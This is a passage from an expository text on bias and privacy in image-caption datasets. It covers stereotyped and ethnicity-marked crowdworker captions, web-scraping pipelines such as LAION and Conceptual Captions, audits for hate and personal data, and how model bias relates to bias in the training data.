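The collection is poorly suited to studying how this affected descriptions of people because the public version leaves out photographs that show faces, to protect privacy. Gurari and colleagues found words such as "man", "person" or "hand" in the captions of only 27.6 percent of the images. They suspect that most of these images show parts of people, such as hands and legs, or a person on a magazine cover or product box.

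One worker stated a person's gender from a hand alone. *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of tasks for instruction tuning, reuses the VizWiz captions and prints several for the same photograph of a food carton. One begins with "a woman's hand" and another with "a person". In a third, the worker tells the photographer that the juice is "right at your fingertips". That caption may be the most useful, since the hand probably belongs to the person who wanted to know what was in the carton.

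### Five captions of two people

Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined whether captions without context really contain only what the image shows. His first example, image 8063007, shows a man and a woman facing each other indoors. One worker mentioned her blond hair, his bald head and his crossed arms. The other four captions were:

- "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture."
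- "A manager talks to an employee about job performance."
- "A hot, blond girl getting criticized by her boss."
- "Sonic employees talking about work."

Sonic is an American fast-food chain, so the last crowdworker may have recognised something in the picture. Two of the captions describe the woman as the subordinate and none describes her as the boss, although nobody had told the crowdworkers who managed whom. The photograph could look exactly the same if she were the manager and the man were a sulking employee.

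Earlier researchers had noticed speculative captions and worried that they made the data less accurate and less consistent. Van Miltenburg thought consistency was the wrong concern, because if enough workers share a stereotype, their captions will be consistent but still biased.

After looking through part of the collection, he sorted the unwarranted inferences into six kinds.

| Kind | Example from Flickr30K |
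|---|---|
| Activity | The man with crossed arms is giving a "stern lecture" |
| Ethnicity | Dark-skinned people are "African-American", whether or not the photograph comes from the United States |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A man fastens his climbing harness in order to have some fun |
| Relation | Older people near children are their parents |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer |

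The Flickr rule against unfounded assumptions arguably covers all six kinds of guess. COCO's instructions would exclude very few of the guesses. The ban on imagined speech might rule out the one about a lecture, and the ban on future events might rule out a few of those about goals. Van Miltenburg collected examples without counting how often each kind occurs, so his list shows the range of guesses but not how many captions contain one.

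Some guesses sound harmless, such as describing a man and a boy in a park as "a father and his son". Most adults photographed with small children in a park may well be their parents, and a reader might prefer that caption to "a man and a boy". Other guesses are bizarre. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* reports that a German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. A model will seldom pick up a guess that only one worker made, so the plausible guesses are more likely to reach a user, and they are also harder to notice.

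### Whose ethnicity gets a mention

Marking is harder to find than an unwarranted inference because each caption can be accurate by itself, and the bias appears only when captions of different groups are compared. Van Miltenburg looked for it in captions of babies, whose clothes and activities give workers little reason to mention one baby's ethnicity and not another's.

He searched for "baby" preceded by words such as "Asian", "black", "white" or "skinned", then counted how many of each image's five captions mentioned ethnicity. The search found three images of Asian babies, four of Black babies and five of white babies. On average, 60 percent of the captions for these images of Asian babies mentioned ethnicity, compared with 40 percent for Black babies and 20 percent for white babies. The figure for Asian babies includes captions that mentioned the mother's ethnicity instead of the baby's.

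These percentages are easy to misread. They don't mean that workers mentioned ethnicity in 20 percent of all captions of white babies, because they leave out every image where nobody mentioned it. An image enters the calculation only if at least one of its five captions has an ethnic word, so no group can average less than 20 percent. Suppose that each worker independently mentions a baby's ethnicity with probability $p$. The expected share among the images that enter the calculation is then

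$$\text{average share} = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^5}$$

The denominator is the probability that at least one of five workers mentions ethnicity. The average share is 20.4 percent when $p = 0.01$, or one caption in a hundred, and about 52 percent when $p = 0.5$. So the 20 percent for white babies is what we would expect if workers almost never mention that a baby is white.

To find the real rates, van Miltenburg went through all 697 images with "baby" in a caption. He counted 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 Black babies. The rest showed no baby or fitted none of these groups. Dividing the marked images by these totals gives:

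| Group | Images of babies | Images with an ethnic word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% |

The white share is just under 1 percent before rounding, so workers were about five times as likely to mark an image of an Asian baby as one of a white baby, and about eleven times as likely to mark one of a Black baby. Both ratios are rough because they depend on three and four images. The search would also have missed an image whose only marked caption said "an Asian infant". Even so, the search found no ethnic word in the captions for most images of Asian and Black babies.

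Chen and colleagues' simple model of captioning helps to separate marking from guessing. In the model, $p$ is the probability that a worker uses a word when the thing it names is in the picture. It is high for "elephant", because almost everyone mentions an elephant, and low for "bright". Marking means that $p$ differs between groups, as when workers use "Black" for Black babies more often than "white" for white ones. The model also assumes that workers never use a word for something that isn't there. This is reasonable for elephants, but it fails when a worker writes "boss" or "grandmother" about a stranger who is neither.

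### The same habit in Dutch and German

Marking ethnicity in one English collection could be a peculiarity of American workers, so Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen repeated the check on 1,014 Flickr30K photographs with five captions each in English, Dutch and German. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* reports that workers in all three languages often marked the ethnicity of people who were not white. Dutch and German workers called someone white only to contrast them with a person of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English captions followed the same pattern, with five exceptions. The comparison did not count words such as "blonde" and "brunette", which may signal whiteness indirectly.

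The three researchers offer several explanations. Some pictures show traditional dress, such as a kilt, worn to signal membership of a group. White people are also the majority in all three countries, so workers may treat being white as normal and not mention it. Finally, some photographs are dull, so a worker who fears that "a man standing" will be rejected needs something else to say and can always mention skin colour.

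Captions from Asia support the second explanation. The researchers cite a comparison in which English-speaking workers called a woman taking a photograph "Asian", while Chinese workers called her "middle-aged". In a Japanese project, workers captioning COCO's mostly Western photographs used "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the organisers changed the guidelines to forbid those words. Which group goes unmarked seems to depend on who is writing. The Japanese case also suggests that a specific instruction may work where a general warning against assumptions does not, although removing a word doesn't change how the worker sees the picture.

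This evidence is limited because English, Dutch and German are related languages from Western countries, and because the researchers came up with their explanations after seeing the data. They call these explanations hypotheses that still need to be tested in experiments.

Workers also reveal what they regard as normal when they mention what is missing. In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) searched for words such as "not" and "without" and found them in 0.56 percent of Flickr30K captions and 0.54 percent of COCO's. "A man without a shirt playing tennis" makes sense only if players are supposed to wear shirts. Of the Flickr30K negations, 32 percent were about people without shirts and 7 percent about people without shoes. For 86 percent of the Flickr30K images described with a negation, only one of the five workers used one, so using a negation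 was mostly a personal choice.

### Twenty ways to label a stranger

Workers chose to mention many things besides ethnicity. For a 2018 taxonomy of labels, van Miltenburg and colleagues started with 19,634 distinct phrases for people in Flickr30K. That was too many to sort by hand, so they kept the 5,526 that ended in a gendered noun such as "woman" or "boy". Correcting typing errors and removing irrelevant words left 3,401.

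The workers' descriptions were sorted into 20 categories, until about 10 percent remained that did not fully fit. Some categories, such as hair, height and clothing, mostly concern appearance, but others require knowledge that a photograph rarely gives. Workers called strangers "Mormon", "middle class", "unemployed" and "ill", and described their emotions with words such as "pensive" or "weary". They also judged people's looks with words such as "sexy", "ugly" and "tacky looking". For beards alone, workers described the kind, colour, length, size, tidiness and styling.

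The taxonomy counts each distinct phrase once, so it doesn't show whether "unemployed" appears in one caption or a hundred. Because of how the researchers selected phrases, it also can't show how often workers avoided gender by writing "person". A 2020 study of nine captioning systems examined how systems trained on such captions describe people.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues thought that automatic labels for religion, weight or social group would probably do more harm than good. The shoppers Stangl's team interviewed might disagree about weight, since they wanted to know a clothing model's body shape. This supports setting rules by situation, which the taxonomy's makers also recommend.

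Agreement among workers doesn't prove that they are right. In another team's study, participants rated photographs of strangers for traits such as being responsible, egotistical or emotionally stable, and a program learned to predict the ratings with varying success. Such ratings record impressions, and people may agree that a face looks responsible without knowing anything about how the person behaves.

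### Why workers guessed anyway

Crowdworkers captioning Flickr images speculated despite instructions not to. *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* attributes this partly to the lack of context, which was meant to prevent speculation. Describing a scene usually involves interpreting it, which means filling in missing information. A friend who sent the photograph of the man with crossed arms would explain who he was. The workers had no such explanation, so they made up a story that fitted the image.

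The instructions didn't say who would read the captions or what they were for, which probably encouraged guessing too. The workers who wrote the German captions discussed the task's purpose on online forums. Someone who doesn't know whether a caption is for a picture library, a children's book or a blind reader may write whatever makes a better story, such as "A worker is being scolded by her boss" instead of a description of two people standing in a room.

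VizWiz workers' comments suggest that telling workers who the captions are for helps only a little. Simons and colleagues analysed 1,064 comments from 577 workers. Sixteen comments asked for the purpose of the images or other context, twelve expressed uncertainty about colours, and two asked whether the users were totally blind or had low vision. The most common request, in 104 comments, was for examples of good captions, because the instructions mostly covered what not to write. Fifty-five comments included some version of "I hope this helps", and the researchers often couldn't tell whether the worker meant to help blind people or the research team.

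Agreement between workers didn't improve either. The 2020 paper on reference data raised the hope that telling workers who would read their captions would make the captions more uniform. Gurari and colleagues measured how similar each image's five captions were, and the scores were close to COCO's and, if anything, slightly lower. But the photographs were very different from COCO's, and many were blurred or badly framed. A fair test would give two groups of workers the same photographs and tell only one group who the reader is.

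Working conditions probably contributed too. VizWiz workers earned 55 cents for five images, and the median worker spent just under four minutes on them, or about 47 seconds per image. Workers needed an approval rate of at least 95 percent to take part, so a rejected task could mean losing future work as well as the fee. Eight comments mentioned this risk. Fourteen discussed the length rules, and one worker said it could be hard to reach eight words without filler. COCO also had an eight-word minimum. "A man in a blue shirt" is two words too short, and adding "young", "Asian" or "happy" would bring it closer. Nobody has shown how many ethnic labels or guessed moods began as filler, but the rule encourages workers to add details even when they have no good ones to add.

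Workers added the guesses about feelings or motives in COCO and Flickr30K without being asked, whereas researchers explicitly requested such guesses for some later datasets.

### Should someone take the guesses out?

Van Miltenburg doubted that bias should be removed from captions, because cleaned captions might no longer represent how people describe pictures. He also thought stereotypes could help in understanding what people say. A program that has to find "the baseball player" in a set of photographs can do so more accurately if it takes into account that speakers who use the phrase usually mean a man. Biased phrases can also be hard to identify. Someone who writes "a girls basketball game" may think of basketball as a men's sport, or may be giving a helpful detail.

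The argument from representativeness is good for a linguist studying how people talk, but much weaker for a developer whose product describes strangers to blind readers, because those readers were not told to expect a typical crowdworker's caption. Van Miltenburg partly accepts this, saying it may be useful to suppress bias in systems that produce descriptions and to emphasise it in systems that interpret them.

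He suggests that a captioning model could learn separate representations of what the image shows and of the expectations people bring to it. That is attractive, but ordinary captions don't indicate which words describe the image and which reflect expectations. He also suggests training on several languages, so that no single country's habits dominate. His later results make this look less promising, at least for German and Dutch, whose speakers marked the same groups and made the same sorts of guesses as Americans. Chinese or Japanese captions would add more variety, along with a different idea of who counts as foreign.

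Leaving the captions unchanged also affects evaluation, because researchers use them to score models. BLEU, a measure used on COCO's evaluation server, is based on how many of a model's words and short phrases appear in the human captions. Suppose one model describes image 8063007 as "A manager talks to a worker" and another describes it as "A man talks to a woman". All six words of the first sentence appear in the five Flickr30K captions, but only five of the six words in the second do, because no crowdworker used the word "woman". For pairs of neighbouring words, the first sentence scores four out of five and the second only one. The model that guessed at the people's jobs gets the better score, so if a developer removed such guesses from the training captions but not the test captions, a more careful model could score lower.

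## What do captions scraped from the web add?

Crowdworkers often guessed because they didn't know who was in the photograph, but people who post pictures on the web often do. A news agency gets names from its photographer, and a shop knows which coat the model is wearing. Captions scraped from the web therefore contain facts that nobody could work out from the pixels, along with a lot of text that describes nothing. Hodosh and colleagues avoided such captions, but later collectors accepted them because the web has billions of them.

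### Alt text as collectors find it

Most web alt text looks little like the examples in the museum guides. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1 percent of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 10.9 percent had a filler such as "blank". Many site owners write alt text to rank higher in search results, because search engines use it to identify what an image shows. When Hong and colleagues sorted about 400,000 image-text pairs by type of website, online shops, image hosts and personal blogs were among the most common sources.

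People who write captions for the web have their own reasons for mentioning a person's traits. A stock-photo agency sells to customers who search by keyword, so it might caption a picture "Happy senior Asian couple using laptop at home". The first four words of this invented example state a mood, an age, an ethnicity and a relationship, though the two people may be models posing as a couple.

### Three ways of cleaning it

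Collectors filter this material automatically, and their choice of filter decides which facts about people reach a model. For Google's collection Conceptual Captions, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, started with over 5 billion images from about a billion English web pages. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. An image filter rejects pornography, small pictures and very long or narrow ones. It discards more than 65 percent of candidates.
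2. A text filter requires a noun, a preposition and a determiner such as "the". It rejects text that is repetitive, strongly positive or negative, or full of capitals, and text with words that hardly occur in English Wikipedia. Only about 3 percent of candidates pass.
3. A classifier labels the contents of each image. If no word in the caption matches a label, the pipeline discards the pair, which removes about 60 percent.
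4. The pipeline rewrites the caption. It deletes dates, named places and modifiers such as "Pakistani", and it replaces names with general categories, a technique called hypernym substitution. Some captions become too short or garbled, so this step loses another 20 percent.
5. A last filter keeps only captions whose categories each occur more than 100 times.

About 3.3 million pairs remain, or roughly one image in 1,500.

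In the fourth step, the pipeline looks up names in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things. Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart both have entries of the type "actor", so a caption about the two at a film premiere becomes "actors attend the premiere at festival". Sharma and colleagues also trained a captioning model without this step, on text that still contained names. When they gave it a photograph of the singer Jimmy Barnes performing in Sydney, it wrote that Justin Bieber was performing at the Billboard Music Awards.

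Substitution prevents that kind of error but can cause another. In Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" becomes "actor on the red carpet". The word is true of Chopra, but it comes from a database, not the picture. A model trained on many such pairs may call any well-dressed person on a red carpet an actor, even a producer or a guest. The new caption also omits Chopra's gender, which "Miss" and her first name had indicated.

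Web captions also teach models to name the occasion. Sharma and colleagues trained the same type of model on COCO and on Conceptual Captions. For one photograph, the COCO version produced "a group of men in uniform and ties are talking", and the Conceptual Captions version produced "graduates line up to receive their diplomas". The second caption is more informative if it is right, but it is also a stronger claim about strangers.

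Three years later, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) loosened the rules in *Conceptual 12M* to get more pretraining data. They accepted texts of 3 to 256 words, no longer required a preposition, and left places, dates and numbers unchanged. To protect privacy, they still used software to replace personal names with a placeholder, which appears in about a quarter of the captions. The collection has 12.4 million pairs, with captions averaging 20 words, about twice as many as in the earlier collection. Two annotators judged that 76.6 percent of a sample of 100 captions fit their images well, compared with 90.3 percent in a separate, larger evaluation of the earlier collection.

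The placeholder only partly protects people. In one published example, an unnamed person "was the first US president to attend a tournament" of sumo wrestling, which is enough to identify him. In another, the software wrongly labeled part of a string of keywords and zodiac signs for a sea-turtle wallpaper as a person.

Changpinyo and colleagues also checked which words occur near terms such as "black", "Asian", "woman" and "old", and found no large biases. That check can't detect marking, because it doesn't count the pictures of white people whose captions don't mention their race. Van Miltenburg did make that count, for pictures of babies.

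The third pipeline belongs to LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) took images with alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped very small files, texts of fewer than five characters and duplicates. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each image with its text and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. They also used CLIP to help filter out illegal content. No step removes names. The resulting dataset has 413 million pairs. A successor, described in *LAION-5B* (2022), has 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text.

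CLIP's scores depend on the captions it was trained on. A celebrity's name may raise the score, because CLIP's training data probably paired that name with that face, while a private person's name is unlikely to raise it. The filter may therefore favour captions that name famous people, which affects whether models later name faces.

### One caption in three collections

Suppose a newspaper published the platform photograph with the alt text "Ruth Amsel gives her grandson Leo a hot drink at the reopened station in Leeds, May 4, 2019". If the image and text passed every filter, the rules would produce roughly these captions, where PERSON stands for the placeholder.

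| Collection | Caption that a model would learn from |
|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | person gives her grandson a hot drink at the reopened station |
| Conceptual 12M | PERSON gives her grandson PERSON a hot drink at the reopened station in Leeds, May 4, 2019 |
| LAION-400M | Ruth Amsel gives her grandson Leo a hot drink at the reopened station in Leeds, May 4, 2019 |

If Ruth Amsel were a film star, the pipeline would replace her name with "actor" at the start of the first caption. If her surname were rare enough, the text filter would reject the caption before that replacement.

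All three versions keep "her" and "grandson", so a model trained on captions from even the strictest pipeline learns to state gender and kinship. Conceptual Captions comes closest to checking whether a caption describes what is visible, but it keeps the whole sentence if a single word, such as "station", matches the image.

### Pornography in captions about women

LAION released its data publicly, so outsiders could examine it. Soon afterwards, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed ordinary words into LAION's search page and reported the results in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). "Asian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") all returned images from pornographic websites.

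The search page used CLIP, so these results could partly reflect CLIP's associations. The researchers also searched the captions directly for three words. They counted how many matches had a term such as "porn", "sex", "hot" or "adult" in the caption or the web address, then looked up LAION's automatic ratings of those images.

| Word | Captions | With a listed term | Of these, rated "unlikely" to be unsafe by LAION's tag |
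|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 |

Birhane and colleagues took the last column as a sign that LAION's tag was unreliable, but their word list was crude too. "Hot" and "adult" have innocent uses, and if the check matched words inside longer ones, it would have counted every address containing "photo", which includes "hot".

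The evidence is firmest for "Latina". LAION tagged 918 of the listed images as definitely unsafe, equal to 2.4 percent of all "Latina" captions. Schuhmann and colleagues put the share of unsafe images in the whole collection below 1 percent, and the same calculation gives only 0.5 percent for "Desi". A model trained on this collection would learn what "Latina" refers to partly from pornography, even where the word is accurate.

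### Measuring hateful captions

Next, a larger team asked whether hateful text becomes more common as a collection grows. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. A language program called pysentimiento gave each caption $i$ three probabilities: that it was hateful ($h_i$), that it targeted particular people ($t_i$) and that it was aggressive ($a_i$). The team's main measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of the $N$ captions for which at least one of these exceeds a threshold, here 0.5:

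$$\text{HCR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of captions with } \max(h_i, t_i, a_i) > 0.5}{N}$$

The rate was 0.298 percent in the smaller collection and 0.344 percent in the larger one. The paper gives a deliberately cautious estimate of the increase, nearly 12 percent, by comparing the top of the first confidence interval, 0.304, with the bottom of the second, 0.341. The central estimates differ by about 15 percent. In absolute terms, the rate rose from 3.0 to 3.4 captions per thousand. At the higher rate, LAION-2B-en contains about 8 million such captions.

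Something other than size may explain the rise. LAION also lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger collection, so it accepted pairs that the earlier filter would have rejected. Birhane and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation. Another is that the larger crawl drew more heavily on poor-quality parts of the web.

The classifier also makes mistakes. One caption in the paper is a plea for anyone who knows a certain man to tell him to burn his trousers. The classifier gives it a score of 0.517 for aggression, so it counts towards the rate. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had studied how well the classifier works on different varieties of English. It also isn't designed to find the habits that van Miltenburg described. Calling the man "boss" and the woman "employee" is not hate speech, and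 neither is mentioning a baby's ethnicity only when the baby is Black.

*Into the LAION's Den* also tests whether removing unsafe images removes hateful captions. LAION's image filter helps, since 6.25 percent of the images it rated unsafe had a probably hateful caption, compared with 0.24 percent of those it rated safe. But some of the worst texts, including descriptions of sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures, so a filter that checks only images will miss them.

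### Eight labels for a face

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* compared versions of CLIP with the same design but different training data. It used the Chicago Face Dataset, which contains photographs of 597 people who consented, were paid and stated their own race and gender. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. Each model compared every face with eight sentences of the form "A photo of a criminal". The other seven labels were "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief" and "suspicious person". The table gives the share of faces for which a label was the best match.

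| Training data | "Human being", all faces | "Criminal", Black women | "Criminal", Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 41.3% | 77.4% |

The models had to choose one of eight labels, seven of which were degrading. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the only neutral label was at a disadvantage. If the list had included "man" and "woman", far fewer faces might have matched "criminal". Unsmiling faces against a plain white background also look rather like police photographs. But the photographs are standardised, so none of this explains why the shift towards "criminal" was largest for Black people.

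Counting only the best match also exaggerates the change, but the average probability that the models gave to "criminal" for Black men's faces still rose substantially, from 0.22 to 0.65.

It is much less certain that hateful captions caused the increase. The Hate Content Rate rose by less than one caption in two thousand, while the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose more than fivefold. The comparison involves only two models, and the model trained on LAION-2B-en also trained for longer, on about 32 billion samples compared with about 13 billion. A direct test would be to remove the hateful captions, retrain the model and repeat the experiment. That test would still use labels that a researcher supplied, so it would not show whether a model that writes descriptions calls anyone a criminal by default.

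The problem also appears outside LAION's data. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the web corpus CommonPool, describes a similar test in which models misclassified a significant proportion of people as criminals. Some of the models had trained on images with blurred faces but still classified people's race and gender well above chance. Clothes, surroundings and captions may have provided clues, or the blurring may have missed some faces.

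### Whom the CLIP filter leaves out

CommonPool contains 12.8 billion image-text pairs, which its makers published so that researchers could compare ways of filtering them. Their best method included a CLIP filter that keeps the top-scoring 30 percent of pairs. Hong and colleagues applied this filter to a sample of 12.8 million pairs and examined which ones the filter kept.

The filter kept captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" much less often than captions with other identity words. It was more likely to keep captions with Asian or Latin American identity words if they were also about women than if they were about men. It was also more likely to keep "technology" and "career" in captions about men, and "queen" and "girl" in captions about women.

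Hong and colleagues ran the images through Amazon's face-analysis software, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 pictures. There were 42.1 percent more faces labelled male than female before filtering, and 63.9 percent more afterwards. The researchers call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already smaller. Among the youngest faces, female ones were more common and passed the filter more often, but from about the age of twenty this was true of male ones.

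The pattern is less clear for race. The researchers used CLIP itself to group the faces and found that the filter removed Asian faces most often, followed by white, Latino and Black faces. White faces made up 66.8 percent of the sample before filtering and remained the largest group afterward. All these figures concern perceived gender and race, and the researchers warn that they don't prove CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless alt text.

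The result for words about sexuality could be seen as the filter working properly, since sexual orientation is rarely visible and a caption that states it should match the picture poorly. The same reasoning should also count against "husband and wife", which indicates something about orientation but was not among the keywords. To test whether the filter is consistent, researchers would need to compare captions of same-sex and opposite-sex couples.

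The filter also changes which writers a model learns from. It kept a larger share of the data from stock-photo websites than from any other category, 20 percentage points more than the next, so the filtered data contains proportionally more captions from people who sell pictures by keyword. It also kept an above-average share from well-known American and British news sites. The auditors could not measure how often the stock-photo captions mention that someone is Black or white, because in this corpus both words usually describe clothes.

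### Names next to race, religion and sexuality

Captions that give a person's race or sexuality are sometimes well founded, because the person told a reporter, but their presence in a training corpus is still a privacy problem. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched for personal information in the same sample of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1 percent of CommonPool. Software flagged possible names in 1.3 million captions, though many were false alarms. The researchers then searched for English identity words near full names and checked the results by hand.

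Hong and colleagues confirmed 142 image-caption pairs that linked a full name to a sensitive trait, either in the caption or in text within the image. Race or ethnicity appeared in 81, religion in 42 and sexual orientation in 22, with some overlap. One caption named a high-school student attending a queer event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an article, and the researchers argue that this was not consent to train a model on it. The sample may contain more such pairs, and the full corpus is a thousand times larger.

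Blurring faces protected only some of these people. CommonPool's download program blurs any face its detection software has found. Of the 142 samples, 139 showed a face, and the software had found faces in only 119 of them. Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed at least 100 million faces in the whole corpus. They also found passports, credit cards and birth certificates, and estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés.

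The legal rules depend on where a developer operates. European data protection law covers personal information even if it is public, and gives extra protection to data about race, religion and sexual orientation. California's law exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

### Which web collections remain in use

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a revised version that it had checked against lists from child-protection organisations. According to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*, the check removed 2,236 links. It did not address how captions describe people.

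LAION's collections are still widely used. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls them the most common choice for researchers who want to reproduce CLIP, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. The DataComp datasets, including CommonPool, had passed 2.2 million downloads by the time of the 2025 audit. Both projects distribute lists of links instead of images, so their contents shrink as pages disappear. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links failed. Companies often don't disclose what they train on, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of this text a commercial model was trained on.

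Newer collections may take only the pictures from the web. In *LAION Big Video Dataset*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues gathered 1.3 billion video links from Common Crawl and downloaded 80 million of the videos. They used models to generate the captions rather than rely on text people had written about the videos.

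## How much of a model's behaviour can be traced to its captions?

Knowing how often describers follow a habit is not enough to predict how often a model will. In a hypothetical corpus, captions mention ethnicity for 60 percent of the people in group A, 40 percent in group B and 1 percent in group C. A model that fits these captions perfectly learns those rates, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely wording, then distorts them.

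| Group | Human captions that mention ethnicity | Model that samples from its probabilities | Model that always picks the likelier wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 0% |

A model that always picks the likelier wording widens the difference between A and B from 20 percentage points to 100. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's captions differ between groups by more than the captions it learned from. But the same rule removes the 39-point difference between B and C, so someone who read only the model's output would conclude that the describers had treated those two groups alike.

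The example treats a mention as a yes-or-no choice, but people who write captions choose between words. Suppose the 60 percent for group A consists of 20 percent "Asian", 20 percent "Chinese" and 20 percent "Japanese", while the other 40 percent of captions just say "woman". The most likely word is then "woman", so the model never mentions ethnicity.

The example also assumes that the model can tell the groups apart but detects nothing else in the pictures. Caption writers might mention ethnicity for nearly everyone in traditional dress but for hardly anyone in an office. A model that recognises clothes can learn this pattern, so it will rarely mention ethnicity for exactly 0 or 100 percent of a group. Models also fit their training captions imperfectly, and later tuning can change their wording.

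### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

To compare a corpus with the models trained on it, researchers need to know who is in the pictures, but web captions often leave this out. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the people throughout the collection. Their copy, downloaded in September 2022, had 375.7 million image-text pairs, about 91 percent of the original.

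A detection program found 276.8 million people and drew a box around each. The researchers dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. When one person checked 200 images, the boxes were correct in 82.5 percent of them, 10 percent had a box around something that wasn't human, and 7.5 percent had at least one person without a box.

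Three vision-language models labelled the gender in a sample of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and used them to train a smaller classifier that labelled the rest. They repeated the process for seven categories of race or ethnicity, but found the sample by searching the captions for words associated with each category, such as country names.

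The classifiers were right on 97.2 percent of test boxes for gender and 87.4 percent for race or ethnicity. But "right" here means that they matched labels the three models had supplied. For an independent check, two people labelled 648 images, and the researchers measured agreement on race or ethnicity with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two people scored 0.654 with each other and an average of 0.638 with the classifier. The classifier therefore agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, which makes it a fair substitute for an onlooker, but onlookers often disagree about a stranger's race.

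The classifier never labelled someone male if the human labellers had chosen female, or the reverse. It sometimes chose a gender where they had chosen "unclear", apparently because of clothing, even when most of the person was hidden.

These labels identify 42 percent of the boxes as showing men and 35 percent as showing women. About 28 percent show White people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. In more than half of the boxes, the person's race or ethnicity is unclear.

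### Who appears in pictures with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "arrest" and "terrorist". They compared each group's share of the matching images with its usual share, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels.

| Perceived group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
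| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people appear with crime words about three times as often as their share of the collection would suggest. A separate program rated the tone of the captions. Excluding neutral captions, it rated 40 percent of those for Middle Eastern people as negative, the highest share of any racial or ethnic group. The figures were 33 percent for men and 21 percent for women.

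These numbers don't measure how often a caption calls the person in the picture a criminal. A news caption containing "terrorist" may accompany a photograph of a victim, a soldier or a minister giving a speech. The list also includes "battery", which in web text usually refers to a phone battery. The race labels may add to the effect, because the classifier was trained on pictures that the researchers had found using words for countries and peoples, so it may treat a uniform or a headscarf as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern.

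Contrastive training can't make these distinctions either, so captions about terrorism may move pictures of Middle Eastern men closer to that word, whatever the men were doing. This could help explain why CLIP models matched Black faces with "criminal" in tests by Birhane's team. But Girrbach and colleagues could not confirm such a link for race, because too few captions paired the words they studied with people who were not white.

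### What the figure of 60 to 70 percent measures

There was enough data on gender to compare the collection with the models trained on it. The researchers started with thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the images that showed only women or only men and used the share that showed women as the measure of the word's gender bias in the data.

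They then measured the gender bias of the same word $c$ in CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M:

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean similarity of } c \text{ to pictures of women} - \text{mean similarity of } c \text{ to pictures of men}}{\text{standard deviation of all these similarities}}$$

A positive value means the model places the word closer to pictures of women. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, for pictures of each kind of person and calculated the share that showed women.

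Finally, they drew the straight line that best predicts a word's bias in the model, $y_c$, from its bias in the data. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}$$

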